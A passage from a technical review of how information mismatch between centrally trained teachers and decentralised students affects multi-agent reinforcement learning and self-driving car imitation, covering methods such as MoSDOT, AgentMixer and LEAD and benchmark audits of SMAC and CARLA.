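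This guarantee ensures that the agents' choices agree with the mixer's values, but not that those values are a good fit, as a variation on the two doors shows. Suppose the penalty for peeking is 0.6, so that peeking first is worth 0.4 and guessing is still worth 0. A mixer without the state fits the average values, and the agent peeks. A mixer that receives the state is trained to fit +1 for one door and −1 for the other, with the signs depending on where the prize is, but it must rank the actions the same way in both states. If the data cover every combination equally, ranking one door first, then peeking, then the other door gives a total squared error of 2.11. The best ranking with peeking first gives 2.18, so the agent learns to guess. Peeking ranks first with the original penalty of 0.1, and it can rank first with a penalty of 0.6 if the data are distributed differently.

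Marchesini and colleagues also tested whether the mixer needs the state at all, by replacing it with random noise or zeros. On one map in a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, with settings tuned for each input, the average returns were:

| Method | Global state | Random noise | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 15.8 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| QPLEX | 16.2 | 18.0 | 18.3 |

Before tuning, noise made QMIX much worse. After tuning, the state gave QMIX a small advantage on this map and gave QPLEX none.

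Relying on the state can also restrict what a method can represent. Standard QPLEX code computes its weights from the state instead of the histories, and Marchesini and colleagues showed that this leaves it unable to represent some value functions that satisfy IGM. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same limitation in the state-only versions of its own method, QFIX, and of other methods.

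### Teachers that blend incompatible plans

Copying the teacher is even harder if it mixes several plans. This can happen in offline learning, where a team learns from a fixed set of recordings that may show several good ways to do a task. One approach trains a generative teacher, which turns random noise into joint actions like those in the recordings, and then trains separate actors to imitate it.

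Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, studied teachers trained by flow matching, which learn to move a noise sample step by step towards a recorded action. Standard training pairs noise samples with recorded actions at random, so similar samples can be paired with incompatible plans. The teacher then sends some of these samples to a point between the plans. If the recordings contain only (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), for example, the teacher may sometimes output (0, 0).

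Their method, MoSDOT, fixes the pairing before it trains the teacher. It groups the recorded joint actions into a finite list of plans and allots each plan a share of the noise equal to its share of the recordings. It then divides the space of noise samples into one region per plan, assigning sample z to the plan k with the lowest

c(z, k) − gₖ.

Here c is the squared distance between the sample and the plan, and gₖ enlarges or shrinks the region until it holds the right share. Neighbouring noise samples then mostly lead to the same plan, so the teacher is less likely to blend plans.

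Lee and colleagues tested this with three agents that could each head for either of two landmarks. They compared MoSDOT with standard flow matching and two other ways of training generative models, IMLE and Drifting. The table shows how often an agent's first move pointed towards one of its landmarks, and how often its choice of landmark changed when the researchers redrew only the other agents' noise.

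| Method | Teacher's moves towards a landmark | Students' moves towards a landmark | Choices changed by other agents' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 85.7% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| IMLE | 99.1% | 78.4% | 12.9% |
| Drifting | 95.2% | 36.4% | 30.7% |
| MoSDOT | 98.3% | 97.1% | 0.2% |

The IMLE and Drifting teachers usually produced valid moves, but their students could not copy them well. A student receives only its own noise, so if the teacher's choice also depends on the other agents' noise, the student averages over the teacher's possible choices and heads for a point between the landmarks.

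All eight combinations of landmarks were acceptable in this test, so the agents did not need to coordinate their choices. When coordination is necessary, MoSDOT's students still suffer from policy asymmetry. Lee and colleagues show this with two actors that must choose opposite signs. If a perfect teacher plays (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) equally often, independent copies of it succeed half the time. If the teacher outputs the blend (0, 0) a fraction m of the time, copies that match its frequencies succeed with probability (1 − m)²/2. Removing a 20% blend therefore raises their success rate from 32% to only 50%.

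A shared random bit closes the remaining gap. When the bit is 0, the actors play −1 and +1, and when it is 1, they swap. This reproduces the teacher's behaviour exactly and always succeeds. The actors can generate the bit from a common seed, so they don't need to communicate while acting. Suppose the teacher mixes K plans, and separate agents could carry out any one of them independently. Then log₂ K shared bits, rounded up, are enough.

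The shared random bit lets the actors vary their actions as the teacher does, but they don't need it to earn the reward, since always playing (−1, +1) would also succeed every time. Shared randomness also doesn't replace missing observations. In the bridge example, a random bit carries no information about either agent's size, so the lowest cost separate agents could achieve would still be 2.

MoSDOT's benchmark results were mixed. Its average score across 15 StarCraft datasets was 16.7, compared with 15.6 for each of the two best alternatives. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it averaged 82.6, compared with 65.8 for its predecessor, MAC-Flow. The largest gain was on recordings of random behaviour, where it scored 75.9 and the best alternative scored 34.4. But on three datasets from SMACv2, a more varied StarCraft benchmark, it averaged 11.9, below MAC-Flow's 13.1 and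 the 14.0 of another generative method, DoF. Its score was lowest on a map with ten units per side, where the dataset contained 88,729 distinct plans in 200,000 recorded steps, so few plans repeated often enough to form groups. Scores on that map also varied widely between runs.

### Keeping the joint policy's favourite action copyable

When a teacher randomises, having each student take the action the teacher most often chose for it does not always recover a convention. This works in the sum-to-ten task if the teacher favours one of its two plans. But suppose a teacher of two agents plays (1, 2) 30% of the time, (1, 3) 30% and (2, 1) 40%. The most common action for each agent is 1, so the students would play (1, 1), which the teacher never plays.

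AgentMixer, which Li and colleagues developed for problems like the bridge, avoids this by constraining the joint policy. During training, a network called the policy modifier takes in the global state and the agents' own policies, and produces a correlated joint policy that learns from reward. The constraint, called Individual-Global-Consistency, requires the most likely joint action to consist of each agent's most likely action.

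For continuous actions such as motor forces, the joint policy takes its average action from the agents' local policies, and the modifier controls only the random spread around it. For discrete actions, the modifier adds noise to the logarithms of the agents' action probabilities during training. In both cases, the global state can coordinate exploration while the agents' histories determine the preferred action. The deployed agents act without the modifier.

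Under this constraint, the joint policy in the sum-to-ten task could explore both successful plans but would have to favour one. Li and colleagues prove that AgentMixer's separate policies converge to an approximate correlated equilibrium, where no agent could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. The team may still miss a better plan that requires several agents to change together.

AgentMixer had the highest or joint-highest median win rate on five of six SMACv2 maps, ranging from 50% to 71%. On the sixth it won 47%, compared with 52% for the best alternative. Li and colleagues also tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in which each leg was a separate agent that observed only itself. Local policies trained to imitate a teacher with the full state did poorly in evaluation, even though performance during training was high. AgentMixer did much better. The imitation policies had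 less information than their teacher and no way to coordinate their random choices, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each problem contributed.

### A case where separate actors kept up with their teacher

The examples of policy asymmetry show that splitting a joint plan among separate agents can worsen performance, but they don't show how often this happens. In the November 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, separate actors were not always worse than the central teacher they learned from. The study's method, CARVE, edits a trained team so that it stops using a particular convention, such as one robot blocking a doorway while another passes. The central teacher assigns probabilities to alternative joint actions, and each actor learns only the probabilities for its own part of those actions.

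Wu and colleagues compared the teacher with the independent actors on three simulated robot tasks, using one trained team per task.

| Task | Teacher's return | Actors' return | 95% interval for the difference | Episodes with the unwanted convention, teacher and actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWay | 3.678 | 3.679 | −0.004 to 0.006 | 31.2%, 31.3% |
| Passage | 121.1 | 158.2 | −8.1 to 230.9 | 23.1%, 20.8% |
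| Flocking | 0.604 | 0.557 | −0.286 to 0.035 | 13.8%, 15.7% |

The actors did better than the teacher on Passage and worse on Flocking, but every interval for the difference in return includes zero, so these differences could be due to chance. As Wu and colleagues note, this does not show that the actors and teacher perform equally well, and the interval for Passage is especially wide.

The way CARVE builds its teacher may also have made it easier to copy. The teacher starts from the original team's independent policies and adjusts the probabilities of joint actions according to their estimated value and risk. If those adjustments create little dependence between the agents' actions, little coordination is lost when the students copy the teacher separately. The teacher also does not directly maximise the return over a whole episode, so its students can sometimes outperform it.

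## How does the mismatch show up in self-driving cars?

Much of the research on driving teachers uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes its simulated cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. CARLA also supplies exact data that no real car has, such as the 3D box around every object.

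In Learning by Cheating (Chen et al., 2019), the teacher drives with the exact data, and the student learns to copy the teacher's driving from the sensor readings alone. Driving researchers usually call the teacher the expert.

Later systems changed the expert or the student. Roach, from 2021, used reinforcement learning to produce the expert. TransFuser, from the same year, improved the student by combining camera images with lidar (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert from 2024, can handle every type of hazard in CARLA's newer and harder tests. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) points out that, besides exact positions, PDM-Lite receives the type of each upcoming hazard and the simulator's configuration of it, which no existing perception system predicts.

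At first, better experts produced better students, so researchers tried to make experts drive as well as possible. By 2025, students' performance had levelled off well below that of their experts. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the expert to make it easier to copy and tested whether students improved.

### What the expert knows and the student does not

Nguyen and colleagues call the first mismatch visibility asymmetry. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. The expert knows this and brakes, but the student's recording shows the expert braking on an apparently empty road. If one van in twenty hides a pedestrian, and the expert stops for that one and passes the others at 30 km/h, a student that outputs the average speed passes every van at 28.5 km/h. As in the two-door example, the problem is averaging, and here it produces a student that doesn't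 stop for the pedestrian and barely slows down in case there is one.

Uncertainty asymmetry arises when the student can detect another road user but can't measure its motion exactly. For example, an oncoming car 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second arrives in 4 seconds, so an expert given its speed can safely make a left turn across its path that takes 3.5 seconds. The student has to estimate the speed. If it makes the same turn when the car is actually travelling at 12 metres per second, the car arrives after 3.3 seconds and hits it.

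Intent asymmetry means that the expert has more detailed route information than the student. The expert follows a dense line that shows exactly where to change lanes. The student receives only one target point, a GPS coordinate further along the route. If that point is in the next lane, the student can't tell whether to move over now or after passing the car alongside. This mismatch is easier to fix than the other two, because a real car's navigation system could supply a more detailed route.

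With so little route information, students tend to steer straight for the target point, which researchers call target-point bias. This helps a car that has drifted off its route to return to it, but the car may also swerve towards a point in the next lane when traffic or an obstacle is in the way. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias persisted when they improved the student's representation of the scene, which earlier work had blamed for the problem.

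### How CARLA scores a drive

CARLA's main measure is the driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction score.

Route completion is the percentage of the route the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1, and each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light, multiplies it by a number below 1. If a collision multiplies it by 0.6, a car that finishes its route with two collisions scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The success rate counts only routes that the car completes without any infraction.

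Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one hazard. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, and Jaeger and colleagues count between 5 and 21 hazards on each. The difference in length has a large effect on scores. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of a collision at each hazard, so that each hazard multiplies its expected score by 0.96. Its expected score is 96 on a route with one hazard and 59 on a route with 13. Halving the collision risk raises the first score to 98 and the second to 77. A small gain on Bench2Drive can therefore correspond to a large gain on Longest6 v2.

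### What changed in the expert and the route

Nguyen and colleagues started from PDM-Lite and made six changes. The first three limit what the expert can react to, and the others make it drive more cautiously:

- It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking account of their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It stops only for traffic lights that the cameras can see.
- It drives no faster than nearby traffic, even when the speed limit is higher, because the student doesn't receive the limit and only sometimes sees the signs.
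- It brakes when a visible hazard is close, without waiting for an exact prediction of a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

They then trained the same student network on recordings from this expert, matched to the original recordings in amount and location. Two further steps changed how the student receives its route. The table shows average driving scores over three training runs and the spread between runs.

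| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original student, PDM-Lite recordings | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Recordings from the new expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Recurrent stage removed from the student | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Training on the new expert's demonstrations raised the student's score on Longest6 v2 by 11.5 points, well beyond the variation between runs. The old and new experts both scored 73 on that benchmark, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier for the student to learn from rather than from better expert driving.

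It's less clear how much of this gain came from removing hidden information. Nguyen and colleagues made all six changes together in this comparison, and more cautious demonstrations can help even a student that is given the position of everything around it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a student that received the true positions of surrounding traffic, but the student still sometimes scraped obstacles because PDM-Lite passes so close to them that a small copying error causes a collision. Wider margins make such errors less likely to cause a collision, whatever causes the errors.

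The next step removed a recurrent stage and gave the student no new information. In the older student, a large planning network combined the sensor data into a path, and a small recurrent network then adjusted that path using the target point. The small network had only 64 internal values, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that this bottleneck let the target point outweigh the scene. The student also chose its speed without using the target point, so after leaving the route it could steer sharply towards the point at an unsuitable speed. Removing the small network and feeding the target point into the large one along with the sensor data added 6.6 points on Longest6 v2.

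Finally, they gave the student the previous, current and next target points, and switched to the next one earlier. The 1.4-point gain on Longest6 v2 could be chance, but the 2-point gain on Bench2Drive is large compared with the spread. Weakening the target-point bias made the car stray from its route more often, because it no longer steered so strongly back to the target. Other infractions generally fell over the three steps.

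The main results come from a later version of this student, TransFuser v6, and reflect other changes besides these three steps. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 73 hours of driving instead of 40, added radar, and tried different cameras and image networks. The best version scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive, where its success rate was 86.8%.

The sensor comparisons provide more direct evidence that missing information matters. With cameras alone, a version with a smaller image network scored 43 ± 1 on Longest6 v2. Adding radar, which measures distance and speed, raised this to 52 ± 1, and adding lidar as well gave 54 ± 5. The same version scored 57 ± 3 when its cameras covered 140 degrees instead of the full circle, so seeing more of the surroundings didn't help. The larger image network raised the score from 57 to 62.

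### How much of the remaining gap is hidden information?

TransFuser v6 still scored 11 points below its expert on Longest6 v2. The gap was much wider in Town13, a large town that Nguyen and colleagues left out of training. The 20 routes there average 12.4 kilometres and contain about 100 hazards each. The student's driving score on them was 3.5, compared with 36.3 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to behaviour cloning, because errors compound and the student hasn't learned to recover after leaving the route.

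PlanT 2.0 helps to test this explanation. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning on PDM-Lite's driving, much like TransFuser v6, but gave it the true positions of surrounding traffic. It scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above the expert's 73. Cloning can therefore produce a student that matches its expert on these routes, and the difficulty of working from sensors could account for most of TransFuser v6's 11-point gap.

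But other differences between students can matter just as much. Jaeger and colleagues trained the earlier PlanT, which also received true positions, to imitate PDM-Lite. It still scored about 62 on Longest6 v2, the same as TransFuser v6. The newer version has richer inputs and represents its plans differently.

In Town13, true positions closed only a small part of the gap. The driving score is hard to interpret on such long routes because a car can sometimes score higher by stopping early than by driving on and committing more infractions. Researchers therefore also report a normalised driving score, which adjusts the infraction penalty for the distance driven. In the table, TransFuser v5 is the older student that Nguyen and colleagues started from.

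| Student | Input | Town13 left out of training | Town13 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 | Sensors | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| TransFuser v6 | Sensors | 4.0 | 14.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 13.4 | 28.6 |

PDM-Lite scored 58.5 in Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation and 61.6 in the figures that Gerstenecker and colleagues use. The cloned student scored far lower even with true positions, so most of the gap in this town must have causes other than hidden traffic. PlanT 2.0 isn't a perfect control, because it doesn't receive everything its expert uses. For example, the expert accounts for roadside fences, but PlanT 2.0 gets no information about them and repeatedly hits them on one type of bend.

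Gerstenecker and colleagues also found failures in which the model had the information it needed. PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in its recordings a car that has begun to pull out always keeps going. PlanT 2.0 learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. When they rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees with oncoming traffic, its planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, because the model had learned to ignore the oncoming cars in its input.

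*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides a broader test of this kind by pairing familiar CARLA routes with altered versions at the same places, for example replacing a pedestrian with an animal or blocking the whole road. On the altered routes, PlanT 2.0's success rate fell from 85% to 58%, and that of TransFuser++ (also called TransFuser v5) fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. A version of PDM-Lite with rules for the new hazards succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them were solvable. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

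### LEAD's student on new hazards

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to LEAD's scores. It tested a public version of TransFuser v6 on 100 new CARLA routes with roadworks, jaywalkers, and pedestrians and other vulnerable road users hidden behind vehicles or buildings. For comparison, it also tested SimLingo, a camera-only student whose training also relied on PDM-Lite. TransFuser v6's driving score fell from 94.7 on Bench2Drive to 40.0 on the new routes, and SimLingo's fell from 85.1 to 41.0, so TransFuser v6 lost its lead.

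| Hazard | Routes | TransFuser v6 success rate | SimLingo success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 75 | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 46.7% | 80.0% |

The routes with hidden road users are the most relevant to visibility asymmetry, and there the student of the aligned expert did worse, with 7 successes against 12. That difference could easily be chance, and the two students also differ in their networks and sensors. But LEAD's changes might plausibly not help here, because an expert that ignores people the cameras can't see has no reason to slow down at a blind corner in case someone is there. Its demonstrations are easier to copy because it no longer brakes for reasons the student can't observe, but they may still lack the caution the student needs, just as the teacher at the two doors never demonstrates peeking.

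Some of the collisions happened after the hazard had come into view. On a stormy night route, a child ran into the road and was visible to TransFuser v6's cameras for 1.2 seconds before impact. The car alternately braked and accelerated, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. Earlier caution would have helped both cars, but neither braked steadily once the child was visible.

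### Training on the student's own mistakes

If compounding errors cause much of the gap, students should improve when they train on situations their own driving produces. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SimLingo as the student. The student drives in CARLA, and the expert takes over when a short simulation predicts that ordinary braking won't prevent a collision but another manoeuvre would. The student then trains on the expert's corrections, mixed with some of its original data. SimLingo's driving score rose from 22 to 45 on Longest6 v2 and from 85.1 to 90.1 on Bench2Drive.

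The expert in this method plans only around road users in the student's field of view, which resembles LEAD's visibility change. Zhong and colleagues also discard the moments before a crash if the student couldn't see the other road user. Restricting the expert's view lowered its own score on Longest6 v2 to 55, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite, although the two experts also differ in other ways. The student still improved more than a student trained with unrestricted PDM-Lite and simpler rules for taking over, whose score reached 36.

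To see what each part contributed, Zhong and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the effect on Bench2Drive.

| Part removed | Loss in driving score | Loss in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of takeovers | 3.4 | 7.7 points |
| Wider choice of manoeuvres for the expert | 2.7 | 5.6 points |
| Matching the expert's field of view to the student's | 0.6 | 2.9 points |

Matching the field of view mattered least, which suggests that compounding errors and the quality of the corrections mattered more for this student than hidden road users. However, each result comes from a single trained model, and Bench2Drive's short routes can hide differences that would be larger on Longest6 v2. The test also leaves out uncertainty asymmetry, which LEAD's more cautious expert was meant to reduce.

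### Evidence from recordings of real roads

Researchers can also test driving models in simulators that reconstruct real drives from recorded sensor data. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) used one of these, AlpaSim, to continue training a camera-only relative of TransFuser v6. The teacher first learned by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator without images, using maps and the boxes around other road users. It then provided DAgger-style labels for training the camera-only student in AlpaSim.

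The student's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 on a scale where 100 means making enough progress in every scene without causing a crash or leaving the road or recorded route. Training it to imitate the human drivers in the same recordings lowered the score to 12.8. The teacher scored 64.8, and Da Col and colleagues give three possible reasons for the remaining gap of 23 points: the student saw only images, it planned a path while the teacher chose steering and acceleration directly, and the extra training was short and changed only part of the network.

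Da Col and colleagues examined the second reason in a separate simulator where teacher and student received the same information. The teacher scored 93.3, a student that chose steering and acceleration scored 93.0, and a student that planned a path scored 87.8. So imitation can work almost perfectly when the student has the teacher's information, and the form of the student's output can cause some of the loss. The researchers did not measure how much of the gap in AlpaSim came from the missing information.

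The same experiments show that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches. Two teachers with memory scored over 97, but their students drove only 1.8 and 2.1 kilometres between infractions, compared with 2.9 for students of the teacher that scored 93.3. Da Col and colleagues think this is partly because the teachers' decisions depended on earlier events, while the students had only the current observation. The students also copied the teachers' jerky driving. They still had a higher main score than the other teacher's students, at almost 97 compared with 93.0.

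Some failures in reconstructed scenes have little to do with other traffic, hidden or visible. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 ordinary turns from three simulators that use such scenes. The models passed 36% of the turns on average, whereas replays of the original human drives passed between 88% and 100%, depending on the simulator. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

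Small errors in direction often determined whether the car passed these turns. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Correcting the direction of the planned path, usually by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns that Gao and colleagues tested. They then trained a lane-keeping model to make turns. Its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded drives, and to 76% after DAgger training on its own driving. This is good evidence that errors compound, although the experiment did not measure the effect of hidden information.

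Nguyen and colleagues also added LEAD's simulated data to the real recordings used to train a camera-only student. Its scores rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on the harder NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark where human driving scores 8.10. These benchmarks assess planned paths from recorded or pre-rendered views, so the car never has to deal with the results of its own driving. The researchers also used only LEAD's labels for what was in each scene, leaving out the expert's driving because it differs in style from human driving. The gains therefore show that simulated scenes can help a model interpret real ones, but not whether a better-aligned expert produces a safer driver on real roads.

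## Do standard multi-agent benchmarks reveal the failure?

Standard benchmarks usually don't reveal the failure, because in many scenarios agents can do well without the information they lack. Most multi-agent benchmarks are partially observable, meaning that they hide part of the global state from each agent. But hidden information can cause the failures described so far only if it affects what an agent should do and the agent can't work it out without taking extra actions.

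Small changes to the two-door example show how a benchmark can miss the problem. Suppose the prize starts behind the left door in every episode and switches sides at every step. The agent still observes two closed doors, but it can infer where the prize is if it has the timestep. A student that copies the teacher with access to the state now earns +1 every time, so the score no longer reveals the flaw in the training method. The same happens if the doors have windows that make the prize visible in the current observation, or if the only hidden fact is the colour of the wall behind the doors, which doesn't affect the choice.

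### StarCraft battles won by the clock

For years, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was the usual test for CTDE methods. Its 14 scenarios are small StarCraft II battles. Each agent controls one unit, sees only within a fixed range and can't send messages. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. By 2022, the best algorithms won almost every battle in most scenarios.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much of this success depended on observing the battle. They trained open-loop policies, which received only the agent's identity and the timestep and so followed a fixed schedule whatever happened. The comparison policies received the usual observations plus the timestep. Both kinds trained with a critic or mixing network that received the global state.

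Open-loop policies trained with MAPPO, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, won as often as the ordinary ones in several scenarios, including 2s3z and 3s5z. They also had high win rates in 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, though well below those of the ordinary policies. Open-loop QMIX did well in 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO learned nothing. At least one of the two methods found a good open-loop policy in all but four scenarios.

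A fixed schedule can work because SMAC starts every battle with the same units in nearly the same places, and little varies after that. Ellis and colleagues also trained networks to predict QMIX's team values with all state and observation features blanked out. For most of an episode, the error was only 5 to 10% of the average value.

The open-loop policies also received the list of actions available at each step, and SMAC lists an attack only when its target is in range. The results show that agents could win many battles without their normal observations, but they don't prove that the clock alone was enough, because the list may have helped.

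### What the new version changed

SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle, and it replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges that depend on unit type. Open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map.

Random starts force agents to use their observations without making hidden information important. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" when one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer. In SMAC, units start close together and see further than they can shoot, so most of what matters to a unit is already in view. Giving the critic the global state neither helped nor hurt much on SMACv2, where MAPPO performed almost identically to IPPO, a version in which each critic sees only its own agent's history.

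Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally, but its teammates may be unable to see it for the rest of the battle, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps when every agent could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it. This difference was small until the researchers removed the list of available actions. They think the list had led agents to favour attacks because it prevented them from choosing impossible ones. The list also revealed which unseen enemies were in range.

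### A policy that keeps the global state

When Li and colleagues tested AgentMixer on SMACv2, they also trained a version of MAPPO that still had the full global state during evaluation. Policies with only local information did about as well, so the researchers concluded that global information is not important for learning on SMACv2.

The main results support the same conclusion. Averaged over six maps, the median win rate was 42% for ordinary MAPPO and 45% for MAT-Dec, whose agents receive every agent's observations when they act. AgentMixer's agents averaged 59% using only local information, so the choice of algorithm made more difference than access to other agents' observations.

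As the two doors show, training on the state can do harm even when seeing the state gives only a small advantage. The SMACv2 comparison is more reassuring, because the local policies trained with a critic that saw the state and still matched a policy that acted on the full state. Any harm from the critic was therefore probably small on these maps, unless the full-state policy made poor use of its larger input. This doesn't carry over to tasks where agents lack more important information, such as the four-legged robot task in the same paper, where students of a full-state teacher did poorly.

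### The same battles with unreliable sensors

Changing the benchmark can change which training method looks best. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduces MessySMAC, which adds noise to the original SMAC maps. Each value in an observation has a 15% chance of having its sign flipped, and every battle begins with ten random steps. The paper compares standard methods with AERIAL, a form of QMIX whose mixing network receives a learned summary of the agents' memories instead of the global state.

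| Original SMAC map | AERIAL win rate | QMIX win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 95% | 95% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97% | 90% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 52% | 59% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96% | 81% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 77% | 67% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 18% | 2% |

Phan and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage for AERIAL on the original maps, most of which they regard as solved. With the noise added, AERIAL did best on all six maps. On the hardest, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, only AERIAL and a simpler variant of it made notable progress.

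The differences were clearer in a four-step version of the two-agent tiger problem, where the best possible average return is 4.8. The methods that relied on the state averaged about −15, because their agents immediately opened the same door without listening. AERIAL averaged about 0. The simpler variant, which lacks the layer that relates the agents' memories to one another, averaged about −8. Its agents usually learned to listen at all four steps, for a reward of −2 each time, and never open a door.

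Another variant gave the mixing network both the state and the agents' raw histories. It also averaged about −15 in the tiger problem, and it came last on every MessySMAC map. Giving the mixing network the right information is therefore not enough if it can't learn to use it.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for these problems across seven groups of scenarios. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with recurrent and memoryless policies, ten times per scenario. (They left MAPPO out of the first version of Overcooked, where agents already see the full state.)

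Their main measure is the difference in average return, J, between policies with and without memory:

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(memoryless).

They paired runs that had the same algorithm, scenario and random seed, then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences were reliably positive. For memory to count as beneficial, the recurrent policy also had to make use of its history. They measured this with history–action relevance:

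HAR = I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ) / H(aᵢ | oᵢ).

The denominator is the uncertainty about agent i's action given its current observation, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty its history removes. Suppose an agent looks behind the two doors, sees them close again and then opens the correct one. Its final view is the same wherever the prize is, so only its memory explains which door it opens, and HAR is 1. If an agent ignores its past, HAR is 0.

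Private information flow measures whether one agent's information helps predict another's action:

PIF = I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) / H(aⱼ | hⱼ),

where each history includes the latest observation. Two further measures concern coordination. Synchronous coordination means that agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other in ways their current observations don't explain. Temporal coordination means that one agent's past helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past reveals.

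The table shows the number of scenarios that met each criterion.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raised return | Private information flow | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robots with joints split among agents) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
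| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked (shared kitchen) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 (kitchen with hidden information) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Recurrent policies used their history to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably raised the return in only 16 (43%). MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. In one of its tasks, a speaker that can't move observes the goal and must guide a listener using a narrow message channel. Memory raised the median return in that task by 14.8.

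The memory result is the strongest part of the audit because it uses a paired comparison of returns. Private information flow is harder to interpret. Separate agents choose their actions from πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ), so once hⱼ is known, agent i's history can't improve the prediction of agent j's action, and the exact value should be zero for every such team. A positive estimate must come from estimation error or from some input the calculation leaves out. Tessera and colleagues compared each estimate with the average obtained after shuffling the agents' actions, but shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history, so it doesn't rule out this kind of error. The estimates do rise between the two versions of Overcooked, as its designers intended, so they may still be a useful rough signal.

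Even the memory test can fail to reveal that a policy relies on the timestep. Memory helped on all nine original SMAC maps in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the benchmark, although Ellis and colleagues had found that open-loop policies could win many SMAC battles. Memory may have helped because a recurrent policy can count timesteps, while a memoryless policy has no access to the timestep unless its observation includes it.

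A lack of benefit from memory is also ambiguous. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and have to learn about their hand from clues, yet memory brought no significant gain. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use recurrent networks well. They stress that their measures describe the policies these algorithms learned, not what each environment requires. A better algorithm might find a Hanabi strategy that depends on memory.

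The audit also shows why training on the global state can look safe. The median difference in return favoured MAPPO over IPPO in 29 of the 32 scenarios where both algorithms ran. But memory brought no reliable benefit in half of the 32, so a critic that failed to teach agents to gather and remember information would have reduced their returns only slightly there. The other 16 scenarios provide better evidence, and MAPPO had the advantage in 15 of them. This suggests that its critic did no net harm there, although faster learning could have outweighed some bias.

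### Agents that succeed without observing anything

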